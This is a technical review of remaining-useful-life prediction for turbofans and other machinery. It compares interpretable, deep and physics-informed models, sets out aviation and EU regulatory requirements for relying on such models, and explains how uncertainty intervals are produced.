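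The order of training protects the meaning of the component scores. Henry and colleagues fitted the first level to the simulator's true health values and then froze it. They then optimized only 63 of the model's 333 parameters, all in the top two levels, to predict remaining useful life (RUL). If they had trained all the parameters for RUL at once, a rule set labelled "compressor efficiency" could have come to output whatever number best predicted RUL. They describe the result as "non-interference, not physical correctness".

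The tree had an RMSE of 11.51 cycles on test engines covering all fault modes, and 8.44 on those where all five components degrade. The closest comparison is a neural network with 10,631 parameters and an RMSE of 8.20 across all fault modes. Two convolutional networks, with about one million and four million parameters, had RMSEs of 12.5 and 6.24. Henry and colleagues decline to rank these results because data preparation differed between the studies. They also capped remaining useful life in their own data, which lowers the error compared with studies that did not. The tree is therefore competitive for its size, but probably less accurate than the better networks.

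Part of the gap comes from keeping the component scores meaningful. When the team let training for RUL reshape the second level, the error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 cycles to 6.78. The paper reports this difference as about 1.3 cycles, but its paired comparison on the same held-out engines gives 2.14, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.34. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) describes another readable design, a neural model with separate internal states for wear and for operating conditions. It improved forecasts of sensor readings on C-MAPSS but did not predict RUL more accurately than a standard recurrent network.

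### What an auditor could check

An auditor could read every rule in the fuzzy tree and compare it with what engineers know about turbofans. Henry and colleagues also designed the tree so that an automated solver could, under stated conditions, prove four properties for all possible inputs:

- Damage scores and RUL stay within their declared limits.
- More estimated damage never increases the predicted RUL.
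- If any component's damage score reaches 1, the predicted RUL is zero.
- The rules cover every input.

They argue that an unconstrained network with a million parameters does not allow proofs of this kind. They did not run a solver on the tree, so the four properties are still unverified design features. The proofs would also not cover data preparation. One step corrects each engine's readings using the first fifth of its life, and nobody can know how long that is while the engine is still in service.

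A larger gap is that the properties concern estimated damage, which can differ from actual damage. The team tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each health value and found none that could reliably identify wear in the fan or the low-pressure compressor. When the team tested the tree on engines with only fan faults, which it had left out of training, the RMSE was 19.59 cycles, compared with roughly 10 to 13 for the other fault files. The tree underestimated the fan's damage and so predicted too much remaining life. Even if a solver confirmed that full estimated damage always gives an RUL of zero, operators relying on the tree would still leave an engine with a failing fan in service.

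Henry and colleagues count it as an advantage that this failure is visible, because the damage score rises partway and then levels off. A remaining useful life (RUL) estimate alone would reveal less. But a mechanic who does not know the true RUL may struggle to tell a fault the sensors barely register from moderate wear that has stopped progressing.

The component scores need similar care. The team checked that its estimates could separate wear on one shaft from wear on the other, but did not test whether they could separate wear in the high-pressure compressor from wear in the high-pressure turbine, which share a shaft. A mechanic could reasonably use the scores to decide which shaft to inspect first, but not to rule out the high-pressure turbine.

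### Whether the states are physical

Henry and colleagues set four conditions for treating an internal value as meaningful. The value needs a definition fixed before training, a target of its own to learn from, protection from later optimization, and evidence that the sensors can reveal it. The AHSMM's damage states have neither a fixed definition nor a target. The training algorithm finds whichever states best explain the sensor readings, and engineers interpret them afterwards.

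The Delft group's statements differ on how closely hidden states match physical damage. Its conference paper says that hidden states in composites "correspond to actual damage progression", from cracks in the matrix to broken fibres. The journal review, discussing the same kind of model, says that the correlation "has not been strictly defined", and Eleftheroglou and colleagues describe the link as only qualitative. A statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity, together with limits on computing time, determined the choice of seven states for the turbofans. An engineer can therefore take "state 5 of 7" as a sign that an engine is well into its decline, but should not expect to find a particular kind of damage inside.

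Ksoulos and colleagues came closer to a fixed definition by naming their three bearing states after known phases of wear. The healthy state ends when vibration exceeds its early average by three standard deviations, which an engineer can check. A clustering algorithm set the boundary between the other two states, and nobody inspected the bearings at that point to see whether the damage had changed.

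The fuzzy tree meets the conditions better, at least for the high-pressure compressor, but only because the simulator supplied the true efficiency and flow capacity of every component on every flight. Airlines rarely have such measurements for the inside of an engine. Without them, an airline could still train an AHSMM on a few failures, but it would need inspections or a trusted physical model to link what the AHSMM shows to a specific component.

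## The case for deep networks trained on many sensors and constrained by physics

Engineers have to do a lot of preparation before a readable model can learn. They must merge an engine's sensor readings into one indicator for an AHSMM, and the fuzzy tree learned from component health values that only a simulator could supply. A deep network (a neural network with many layers) needs neither, and engineers don't have to write down a law for how wear progresses. The network takes in readings from all the useful sensors at once, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters until its RUL predictions match the recorded failures.

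Fink, Wang and colleagues (2020) based their case for deep learning on the limits of hand-designed features. Experts can only design features for faults they know about, the features may not work on another machine, and the task gets harder with every added sensor. A deep network learns its features from the data, including relationships between sensors and over time. They also saw potential for networks to transfer knowledge between units, so that failures on some engines in a fleet could improve predictions for others. But they were cautious about prognosis, which they called "a rather difficult terrain" for deep learning at the time.

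In the Delft tests, extra training histories helped the LSTM more than the AHSMM. But all those histories came from one simulated fleet, so the result is weak evidence of how much a network would gain from training on data from engines that several airlines fly on different routes.

### The lowest recent errors

Networks that use many sensors have reached much lower errors on C-MAPSS than any model in the Delft tests. In *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026) report an RMSE of 9.99 cycles on FD001 and 8.61 on FD003. They trained four networks of different designs on 40-cycle windows from 14 sensors, then trained a set of decision trees to combine their predictions. The best single network, an LSTM, had errors of 12.93 and 11.19 cycles.

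The 9.99 cannot fairly be compared with the AHSMM's best figure of 22.68. Hossain and colleagues made one prediction for each official test engine, at the end of its record, and capped the RUL target at 125 cycles. The Delft group followed 16 engines through their whole lives, including the early cycles, when RUL is hardest to predict. Hossain and colleagues also left out FD002 and FD004, the subsets with six operating conditions.

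The range of RUL in a test can affect the error as much as the model does. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) reports errors between 16.22 and 19.98 cycles on the four C-MAPSS subsets. For predictions with 30 cycles or fewer remaining, the same network's errors were between 5.14 and 7.16 cycles.

Deep networks are also not always the most accurate models. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports an RMSE of 13.28 on FD001 for an LSTM, compared with 15.54 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. But Hossain and colleagues mention an earlier tree-based model, LightGBM, with an RMSE of 7.95 on FD003, which is lower than their own 8.61, and they omit the LightGBM result from their table. In *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026), a transformer was the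 most accurate model on FD001 and FD003, but LightGBM was the most accurate on FD004, where it explained 60% of the variance in the target compared with the transformer's 49%. Those scores come from a validation split, so they are comparable with each other but not with results on the official test engines.

Results are even harder to compare on N-CMAPSS, which simulates whole flights. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) tabulated the methods of 15 earlier studies. Some kept every sensor reading and others as few as one in a thousand. One capped RUL at 65 cycles, another at 120, and many did not report a cap. At least one gave its network the simulator's health parameters, which no airline could measure directly. Eight used only the DS02 subset, which has six training engines and three test engines (*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, 2025).

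Cheng and Miao then tested four networks under one fixed method. They used only the readings from cruise, about 27% of the total, and only inputs that describe the flight or come from measured sensors. The best network, TSMixer, had an average RMSE of 3.46 cycles over nine subsets, but they capped RUL at between 28 and 43 cycles, depending on the subset. A model that always guessed the midpoint would have an RMSE of about 10 if true RULs were spread evenly from 0 to 34 cycles, and about 36 if they were spread evenly from 0 to 125. An error of 3.46 on the short range is therefore not clearly better than 9.99 on the long one.

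### Where engineers can add physics

A network with a low average error can still make a physically impossible prediction. This is most likely where it has few training examples, as is often the case for machines close to failure. Physics-informed learning supplies some of the missing knowledge. Engineers can add physics to the training data, to the network's structure or to the training loss, which is the number that training minimizes. The two-part 2025 review by Fink and colleagues covers structure in Part I and data and loss in Part II.

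Adding physics to the data usually means simulating failures that operators have rarely recorded. Braun, Raible and Huber describe many such projects in their August 2026 systematic review, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*. In one, Dong and colleagues used equations of motion to simulate the vibration of damaged bearings. They trained a network on the simulated signals and then retrained parts of it on a few real ones. The network diagnosed faults more accurately than the conventional classifiers they tried, even when those were also trained on simulated data.

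Physical models can also add data through virtual sensors, which calculate quantities that no physical sensor measures. Pettorossi and colleagues used a model of a fuel cell to estimate its membrane's resistance and water content. They gave these estimates to an LSTM along with the sensor readings, and it diagnosed faults sooner and more accurately than purely data-driven models. With this method, the physical model keeps running in service. If engineers use a simulator only to create training data, nothing prevents the trained network's outputs from violating the physical laws behind the simulation.

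Building physics into a network's structure gives a stronger guarantee. Dourado and Viana built a network for fatigue cracks in aircraft fuselage panels that calculates crack growth at each step from an established fatigue law, while a trainable part adds a correction for corrosion, which the law leaves out. Yin and colleagues chose the final layer of a network for bearings so that predicted remaining useful life could not rise unrealistically. This approach requires a designer to know the relevant physics well, and a structure built for fuselage cracks is of little use for a compressor.

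Changing the loss is easier, because the network itself can stay the same. A physics-informed loss has the form

L = L_data + λ L_physics,

where L_data is the mean squared difference between predictions and measurements, L_physics is the mean squared violation of a physical law, and λ is a weight that the engineer chooses. Suppose the law gives a crack's growth rate for each crack length. The violation is then the growth rate in the network's prediction minus the rate from the law. Calculating it takes no measurement, so the software can check the law at future cycles as well as past ones.

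The law can also be very general. If a health indicator H should only fall, the penalty can be

L_physics = Σ max(0, H_{t+1} − H_t),

which is zero unless health improves from one step to the next. The review by Fink and colleagues prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalize wear instead of recovery.

### How the weight changes a forecast

A battery with one unknown shows what λ does. Suppose the battery still has 95% of its original capacity, and its operator will retire it at 80%. A few noisy measurements suggest that it loses 1 percentage point every 100 cycles, but a law of chemical ageing gives a loss of 2 points. Let g be the loss per 100 cycles that the model settles on. The training loss is

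L(g) = (g − 1)² + λ(g − 2)²,

which is smallest when g = (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ). The battery has 15 points left to lose, so its predicted RUL is 1,500/g cycles. The last column of the table gives the predictions if measurement noise had put the observed loss anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

| Weight λ | Loss per 100 cycles (points) | Predicted RUL (cycles) | Range from measurement noise (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
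| 0 | 1.0 | 1,500 | 1,154 to 2,143 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 909 to 1,111 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 789 | 777 to 802 |

If the law is right, the battery will last 750 cycles. A model trained without the law predicts 1,500. Giving the law a weight of 9 in training reduces the error to 39 cycles. Physics helps most when, as here, the measurements are few and noisy and the law is sound.

A more general law, such as that capacity never rises, would have left the prediction at 1,500 cycles. Capacity falls whether the battery loses 1 point or 2, so the penalty for rising capacity would be zero in both cases.

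Engineers have no standard way to choose the weight. Fink and colleagues warn that a network may ignore its data if the weight is too high, and behave like an ordinary network if it is too low. Most of the studies that Braun, Raible and Huber reviewed used a fixed weight or found one by trial and error. One exception is a supercapacitor study in which E and colleagues used an optimization routine to set the weight. The routine gave the ageing law more weight when data were scarce and less as they accumulated, as an engineer would want.

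### What the August 2026 review found

Braun and colleagues selected 212 papers published between 2012 and May 2025. After reading them in full, they excluded 83 as out of scope, which left 118 original studies and 11 earlier reviews. About half of the studies concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings. The table shows the number of original studies by where physics enters, and some studies appear in more than one row.

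| Where physics enters | Studies | Typical methods | Physics that remains after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 43 | Penalties for violating differential equations, wear laws or one-way degradation | None that the network must obey |
| Network structure | 37 | Damage laws inside the network, maps of how sensors are connected, outputs that cannot reverse | The built-in law or limit |
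| Training data | 25 | Simulated faults and failure histories | None that the network must obey |
| Separate physical model | 20 | A physical model that feeds a network, or a network that corrects a physical model | The whole physical model |

Studies in all four groups consistently report better predictions than those of conventional models. Braun and colleagues do not calculate an average gain, and they could not conclude which kind of physics helps most because they found the solutions too specific to individual problems.

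The comparisons behind these gains are often weak. The clearest way to test whether physics helps is to train the same network with and without it, but only a minority of the studies did this. Most compared a complex physics-informed model with a simple baseline, so the added complexity could account for some of the improvement. In one study of metal fatigue, the researchers fitted the constants in their physical laws to the whole data set before setting aside the test data. This gave the physics-informed model information about the test data that the models it was compared with lacked.

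A battery study by Navidi and colleagues is more convincing. They used the same physical model of battery degradation to generate training data for some models and in the training loss of another. The network with the physics-informed loss was more accurate than an otherwise identical network without it, and than the models that used the physics only through simulated data. This is good evidence that the loss itself can help, at least for batteries, whose physics is unusually well understood.

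There is much less evidence for the other properties a maintenance planner needs. The vast majority of the studies predict only single values. Braun and colleagues don't count the exceptions, but they name seven studies with probabilistic models and only two that examined whether physics improved the uncertainty estimates. They also cite nine studies that report that physics helped models generalize, either to a new setting or to different operating conditions. Most of the evidence on generalization comes from conditions within the range of the training data.

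Better performance on unfamiliar data is one of the main reasons people give for adding physics to a model. *Physics-informed Machine Learning for Prognostics and Health Management* (Sun, Cheng and Wei, 2026) lists it among the benefits. Braun and colleagues found that hardly any study had tested it directly, and that none had connected lower error to better maintenance decisions or lower costs, or demonstrated its model in operation.

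### When the law is wrong

In the battery example, suppose instead that the measurements were right and the law was wrong, so that the battery really has 1,500 cycles left. With a weight of 9, the model predicts 789. Measurement noise would move that prediction only between 777 and 802, so an engineer who retrained the model on fresh measurements would get almost the same answer each time. The engineer could easily mistake that agreement for reliability, but it comes from the law and would be just as close however wrong the law was.

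In this case the operator would discard a good battery. Overestimating the remaining life is more dangerous. If the battery runs hotter than the law assumes, the law might give a loss of 1 point per 100 cycles when the true and measured losses are both 2. With a weight of 9, the network would then predict 1,364 more cycles for a battery with 750 left.

Laws of degradation are often idealized. Fink and colleagues give the example of Archard's law, a standard wear equation that does not capture nonlinear friction or lubrication. The assumption that health only declines also fails after a repair, and it can fail when loads change. A forecast can also satisfy a true law and still be wrong. For example, many batteries reach a "knee", after which their capacity falls much faster, and a model that misses the knee can still satisfy the rule that capacity never rises.

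Braun and colleagues warn that networks with strong physical constraints could give dangerously misleading uncertainty estimates where the physics is inaccurate. They found too little research to judge how often this happens. They suggest that future models include a signal that warns users when the physical assumptions no longer hold. Engineers can already do a simple version of this by comparing the two parts of the loss. If new measurements keep differing from a prediction that fits the physical law well, an inaccurate law is a likely cause, though a faulty sensor could produce the same pattern.

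Physical consistency also does not explain a prediction. Even if a bearing network's RUL estimate is guaranteed never to rise, an engineer would still need a post-hoc method such as SHAP to look for the readings that made it fall. Braun and colleagues found that better interpretability was among the most common claims for physics-informed models but among the least supported. Several studies offered plots in which a network's internal values for different faults form separate clusters. These plots are evidence that the network can tell the faults apart, but they don't show how.

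Physics helps explain a model's diagnosis when the model estimates something that a mechanic can inspect. Chao, Hu and Liu trained a network to reproduce the discharge pressure of a hydraulic pump while also estimating the thickness of the oil films between its moving parts. Their training loss included an equation that links leakage through those films to the pressure. On a real pump with natural wear, they used the estimates to correctly identify the valve plate and cylinder block as the worn pair. They did not compare their method with others, but a mechanic can open the pump and check the diagnosis.

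## The case for judging safety evidence rather than model type

If an airline wants to skip a scheduled inspection because a model indicates that a part is healthy, it needs a regulator's permission. Aviation regulators start from the decision that depends on the model, and they expect more evidence as the possible harm from a wrong output grows. They do not insist that the model be readable or have built-in physics.

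In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) argues for proportionality, meaning that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on that output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA expects the tool to be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

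### From an alert to a cancelled inspection

Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, gives an example of how the demands rise. Integrated vehicle health management (IVHM) is one of several names for aircraft health monitoring. When a bearing in a jet engine starts to break up, it sheds metal into the oil. Magnetic chip detectors catch some of the metal, and mechanics inspect them every 100 flight hours. A manufacturer can also install an oil debris monitor, which estimates how much metal is in the oil and alerts the operator when the amount exceeds a set threshold.

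Suppose an airline first uses the alerts only to order spare bearings early. Mechanics still inspect the detectors every 100 hours, so a missed alert removes no existing protection. The main American guidance is the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022). Under it, an airline needs no authorization for extra tasks that it sets itself and that do not affect airworthiness. Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025) write in *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* that, for uses like this, it may be enough to show that the equipment does not interfere with other aircraft systems.

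The manufacturer then extends the inspection interval to 500 hours and relies on the monitor in between. Mechanics do one inspection in that time instead of five. The approval to change a scheduled task in this way is called a maintenance credit. The FAA expects the monitoring system to have a design approval for this purpose, which makes it "certified for credit". The airline also needs an operating authorization, known as D302, and must give at least 90 days' notice. Its submission should include information from the manufacturer on:

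- the intended function of the system and the end use of its data
- sampling rates, transmission delays and data security
- analysis methods, and the accuracy and integrity of computers on the ground
- what to do when data are missing

Missing data matter more at this stage, because when the monitor sends nothing, it could mean either that the oil is clean or that the transmission link is broken. The FAA notes that mechanics may have to return to the manual task when data are lost. The airline must also train everyone involved, including the data analysts.

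If the manufacturer drops the detector inspection altogether, the monitor becomes the only source of information about the bearing. The FAA calls a judgement based on the monitor alone an airworthiness determination, and the person who makes it needs an appropriate mechanic's or repairman's certificate. The FAA does not accept monitoring as a substitute for the required inspections that airlines must designate for work where a mistake could endanger the aircraft.

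A future engine might have the debris monitor from the start, with no older inspection to compare it with. Rajamani explains that engineers then speak of an airworthiness credit, since nobody can count the inspections saved. The applicant also cannot argue that the monitor is at least as good as a task it replaces.

Evidence keeps accumulating after approval. Airlines have to run a surveillance programme for their maintenance, and the FAA wants health monitoring to feed into it. Operators without such a programme should report any fault that the monitoring system was certified to identify but missed, and any it detected that a workshop test did not confirm.

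### Which inspections monitoring can replace

Manufacturers use a method called MSG-3 to plan scheduled maintenance for large aircraft. They first classify how serious each failure would be, then choose a task to manage it, such as an inspection or a replacement. The International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), through which aviation authorities coordinate this work, agreed in 2018 to add a step. Under its issue paper IP 180, manufacturers can consider whether monitoring could replace the chosen task or be combined with it in a hybrid, as the debris monitor is with its 500-hour inspection.

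The paper restricts monitoring to "non-safety tasks" and also excludes tasks that are candidates for mandatory maintenance arising from the aircraft's certification. The debris monitor could receive credit by this route only if the manufacturer's analysis had placed the bearing failure outside the safety categories. The restriction removes most of the benefit for helicopters. According to Policy Board minutes published by EASA, the helicopter industry's group had little interest in IP 180 because most of the monitored components fall into the excluded safety categories.

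Some readers of IP 180 thought that the staff who certify an aircraft's design also had to certify the computers on the ground. The IMRBPB's later paper, *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021), known as IP 197, limited the certification staff's role to features on the aircraft. Airbus and Boeing both proposed that the operator's national authority approve the ground part, and the board considered their proposals sound but too detailed to include. This division of responsibility is important for machine learning because a model that predicts RUL often runs on the ground. A manufacturer could therefore have certified sensors while the airline still had to justify the model that interprets them.

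SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, offers a broader procedure in two documents. *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2024), or ARP5987A, covers engines. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), or ARP7122, extends the approach to the whole aircraft, and Rajamani expects it to replace the engine document. ARP7122 reduces the design problem to nine questions about the justification for monitoring, the design and its safeguards, and continued validation in service. Rajamani writes that it was written partly to let manufacturers use monitoring without a traditional task as backup.

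### More severe failures need more direct evidence

Older FAA guidance on helicopter monitoring provides the clearest scale of evidence, and Meissner and colleagues use it as a model for large aircraft. The evidence the guidance requires depends on the worst effect of the failure that the system monitors.

| Severity | Worst effect | Evidence for a maintenance credit |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | None accepted under this guidance |
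| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Direct |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or injuries | Direct |
| Minor or none | At most a slight loss of safety margin | Indirect evidence can be enough |

Direct evidence shows that the monitor responds to real damage. It can come from aircraft in service, from trials on an aircraft, or from "seeded" tests, in which engineers introduce a defect and let it grow. For the debris monitor, they could run a damaged bearing on a test rig and check that the debris count rises as predicted. The rig has to reproduce normal flight conditions, since a result from a cool, lightly loaded bearing might not hold in an engine. Indirect evidence includes analysis, engineering judgement and results from similar equipment, supported by validation tests.

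An independent safeguard can reduce the evidence required for the monitor itself. In one example from the FAA guidance, a pilot routinely compares the monitoring data with the aircraft's instruments. Such a check is a practical option for a neural network that nobody can fully explain, provided that it would catch the failures the network misses.

### What EASA expects from a learned model

The FAA's 2022 circular suits the debris monitor better than it suits a trained remaining-useful-life (RUL) model. It defines an alert level as a predetermined value that represents degradation and is set when the aircraft or system is first certified. A forecast of remaining life has no such fixed physical value, and engineers may retrain the model that produces it. EASA's general guidance on machine learning addresses these problems directly.

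EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 0 covers automated information processing with no direct user and no link to a decision. Meissner and colleagues give the finer divisions of the two lower levels that involve a user. At Level 1A, a system helps to gather and analyse information, such as by plotting an engine's wear. At Level 1B, it supports the decision itself, such as by recommending a date to remove the engine. A Level 2 system makes decisions or acts under human oversight, so it might book the hangar while a planner watches and can cancel. A Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

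These levels do not measure danger. A Level 1 system that recommends cancelling an engine inspection could do far more harm than a Level 2 system that books cabin cleaning. Human review is also a weak safeguard if the reviewer approves every recommendation. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

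Developers must also define the operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For an engine model, it might specify the engine type, outside temperatures, flight lengths and sensor sampling rates. An auditor can then judge whether there are enough data by checking them against these conditions. If the domain includes desert routes but every engine in the training data flew only in northern Europe, the data are incomplete however many flights they contain.

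Checks on the data and the training process then form what EASA calls learning assurance. Meissner and colleagues describe several that EASA suggests or requires in its concept paper:

- **Completeness:** Developers can compress the data to two dimensions and plot them, looking for empty regions in the operating domain.
- **Representativeness:** Statistical tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compare the distribution of the data with the distribution expected in service.
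- **Stability:** Developers change or remove some training data and measure how much the resulting model changes.
- **Robustness:** Developers test whether performance holds under foreseeable adverse conditions.

The first two checks depend on knowing what conditions occur in service. Meissner and colleagues note that reliable information about these conditions is hard to obtain. Experts have to judge completeness case by case.

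EASA's framework also includes explainability, but the level of explanation depends on the user and the situation. A mechanic may need to know which component to open, while an accident investigator needs a record of the inputs and outputs. The last part of the framework, safety risk mitigation, addresses the remaining uncertainty. Meissner and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to avoid a "black box", in which case they have to reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level for the task. EASA's approach could therefore accept an opaque network with strong safeguards, and it doesn't automatically accept a model because it is readable. The fuzzy tree for turbofans, for example, is readable but still overestimated the life of engines with worn fans.

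Little of this is binding. The table gives the position of the main aviation documents in late 2026.

| Document | Issuer | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory circular 43-218 | FAA | July 2022, editorial update December 2025 | Active, voluntary guidance |
| IP 180, IP 197 and IP 211 | IMRBPB | 2018, 2021 and 2023 | Agreed changes to the MSG-3 method |
| ARP5987A | SAE International | April 2024 | Recommended practice for engines |
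| ARP7122 | SAE International | May 2025 | Recommended practice for whole aircraft |
| AI concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA | March 2024 | Published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 |
| AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | June 2026 | Consultation draft that adds Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | November 2025 | Proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness |

NPA 2025-07 is the one closest to becoming law. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, and it sets out general specifications without applying them to particular parts of aviation. EASA planned to apply them in a second proposal in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

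### Factories and utilities under the AI Act

The AI Act affects aircraft mainly through aviation law. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Outside aviation and a few other sectors, those requirements can apply directly to a health-monitoring system. A system can count as high-risk in two ways.

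Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that certain EU legislation covers and requires an outside body to assess. The Act's high-risk list also includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Both depend on "safety component", which the Act defines as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A model that schedules bearing changes on a packaging line would usually not be a safety component, because a wrong prediction stops production without hurting anyone. A model that has to detect dangerous pressure in a water network could well be one. Many systems lie between these cases. A power company that uses RUL predictions only to plan extra inspections of a transformer can argue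 that the model has no safety function, but the argument weakens if the company drops regular inspections because of the model.

Articles 9 to 15 then require risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, transparency, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements overlap heavily with the properties researchers list. But for critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

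The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for infrastructure systems and 2 August 2027 for safety components of products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act rather than from guides written before the proposal.

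### Whether the GDPR requires an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A turbine's temperature is not information about a passenger, so the regulation's text gives little support to the suggestion by Salinas-Camus and colleagues that its right to an explanation could extend to dangerous machines.

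The GDPR's rights concerning automated decisions do not cover a decision to keep an engine in service. Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Article 15 lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

The GDPR could apply if a company used maintenance logs to judge its staff. These logs often identify the mechanic who did the work, and a system might use them to decide automatically who loses a bonus. The mechanic could then ask how the system reached its decision, but this would not give anyone a right to an explanation of the engine's remaining useful life (RUL).

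Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure. Article 13 is a better legal argument for interpretability, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The explanation is then owed to the power company or factory, which can act on it.

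### How much evidence is enough

The main weakness of this approach is that the documents seldom specify how well a model must perform. SAE International says that ARP7122 does not answer the question "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The applicant and the regulator have to settle that between them. Meissner and colleagues found the same gap in the FAA's circular, which leaves the necessary standards to the manufacturer, and in IP 180, which requires monitoring to be effective without specifying how to determine this. Their criticism concerns these two documents, and the Policy Board later addressed effectiveness again in IP 211. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but it sets no figure.

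A company could keep excellent records of its data, training and tests for a model that still misses too many faults. Such records help explain why a model failed, but they cannot replace measuring how often it fails.

An obvious benchmark for a model is the human inspection it would replace, and human inspectors miss defects. Meissner and colleagues cite experiments in which people found about 70% of dents on dirty, poorly lit surfaces and 96% on clean, well-lit ones. In a second set of experiments, people found 70% to 98% of visual defects. With longer inspections, people missed fewer defects but raised more false alarms.

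This benchmark is hard to turn into a requirement. Suppose an inspector has a 90% chance of noticing metal on a chip detector, and a damaged bearing sheds metal for 300 hours before it fails. Inspections every 100 hours give the inspector three chances to notice it. If the results are independent, the chance of missing the damage all three times is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. To match this, a monitor that replaced the inspections would have to detect at least 99.9% of failing bearings in time. To show this with 95% confidence from test results alone, engineers would have to test the monitor on about 3,000 damaged bearings without a miss.

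The results may not be independent, though. If the detector is badly placed, an inspector who misses damage the first time will probably miss it the next two times. In the extreme case, three inspections are no better than one, and the monitor only has to match the 90% detection rate of a single inspection. Detecting the damage in all of 29 damaged bearings would then be enough evidence. Assuming independent inspections raises the number of bearings needed about a hundredfold, whatever type of model the monitor uses.

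This makes a universal threshold hard to defend, but it is a good reason for applicants to state a threshold and its assumptions for each use. It also explains why regulators accept analysis, test rigs and safeguards alongside failure counts. Damaging 3,000 engine bearings to approve one monitor is impractical, and real failures are too rare to provide the missing data.

Approvals so far offer limited guidance. Delta Air Lines has used structural monitoring on the rear pressure bulkhead of the Boeing 737 and around its Wi-Fi antennas. Meissner and colleagues report that the technical details of such cases remain undisclosed, so other companies cannot copy the evidence. Also, these systems detect existing damage, which is easier to verify than a forecast of when a part will fail.

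An airline can collect some of the missing evidence before it asks for credit by running the model alongside its normal inspections and comparing the results. Rajamani considers workshop findings the most direct check, because mechanics who take an engine apart can see whether the bearing was damaged. The comparison is most useful if they also open some engines that the model classified as healthy, since otherwise the airline will find false alarms but not missed faults.

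## Whether stated uncertainty can be relied on

A planner who uses a 95% interval to choose a hangar slot relies on such intervals to contain the true remaining useful life (RUL) about 95% of the time. Software can display the intervals even if no one has checked that they do. In tests on simulated engines, nominal 95% intervals have contained the true RUL between 17% and 98% of the time. This rate depends largely on how engineers produce the intervals.

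### Getting an interval out of a network

The simplest way to get a range from a network is to add a second output, so that it predicts both a mean μ and a spread σ. Engineers then train it with the Gaussian loss, which for a true RUL of y is, apart from a constant,

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term keeps the network from always predicting a huge spread, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the predicted spread. If the error is 20 cycles, the loss is smallest at σ = 20, where it is 3.5. It rises to 4.4 at σ = 80 and to 9.6 at σ = 5, so the loss penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. The 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ.

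The network learns σ from the engines it was fitted to, but its errors on new engines are usually larger. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which this kind of training produced spreads that were too narrow. The method also leaves out epistemic uncertainty, since it doesn't account for how the network might have differed with other training data.

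Monte Carlo dropout is meant to estimate how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. Engineers can leave it on when the network makes predictions, run the same readings through perhaps 100 times, and see how much the answers vary. They can also train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Bayesian neural networks give every weight a probability distribution and draw new weights for each run, which usually makes training slower.

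If each run or network also outputs a spread, the two kinds of uncertainty can be added:

total variance = average of σ² + variance of μ.

Suppose five networks predict 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 cycles, each with a standard deviation (σ) of 10. The average of σ² is 100 and the variance of the five means is 50, so the total variance is 150. Its square root is about 12.2, which gives an interval of 36 to 84 cycles. Under the usual reading, the 100 is aleatoric uncertainty and the 50 is epistemic.

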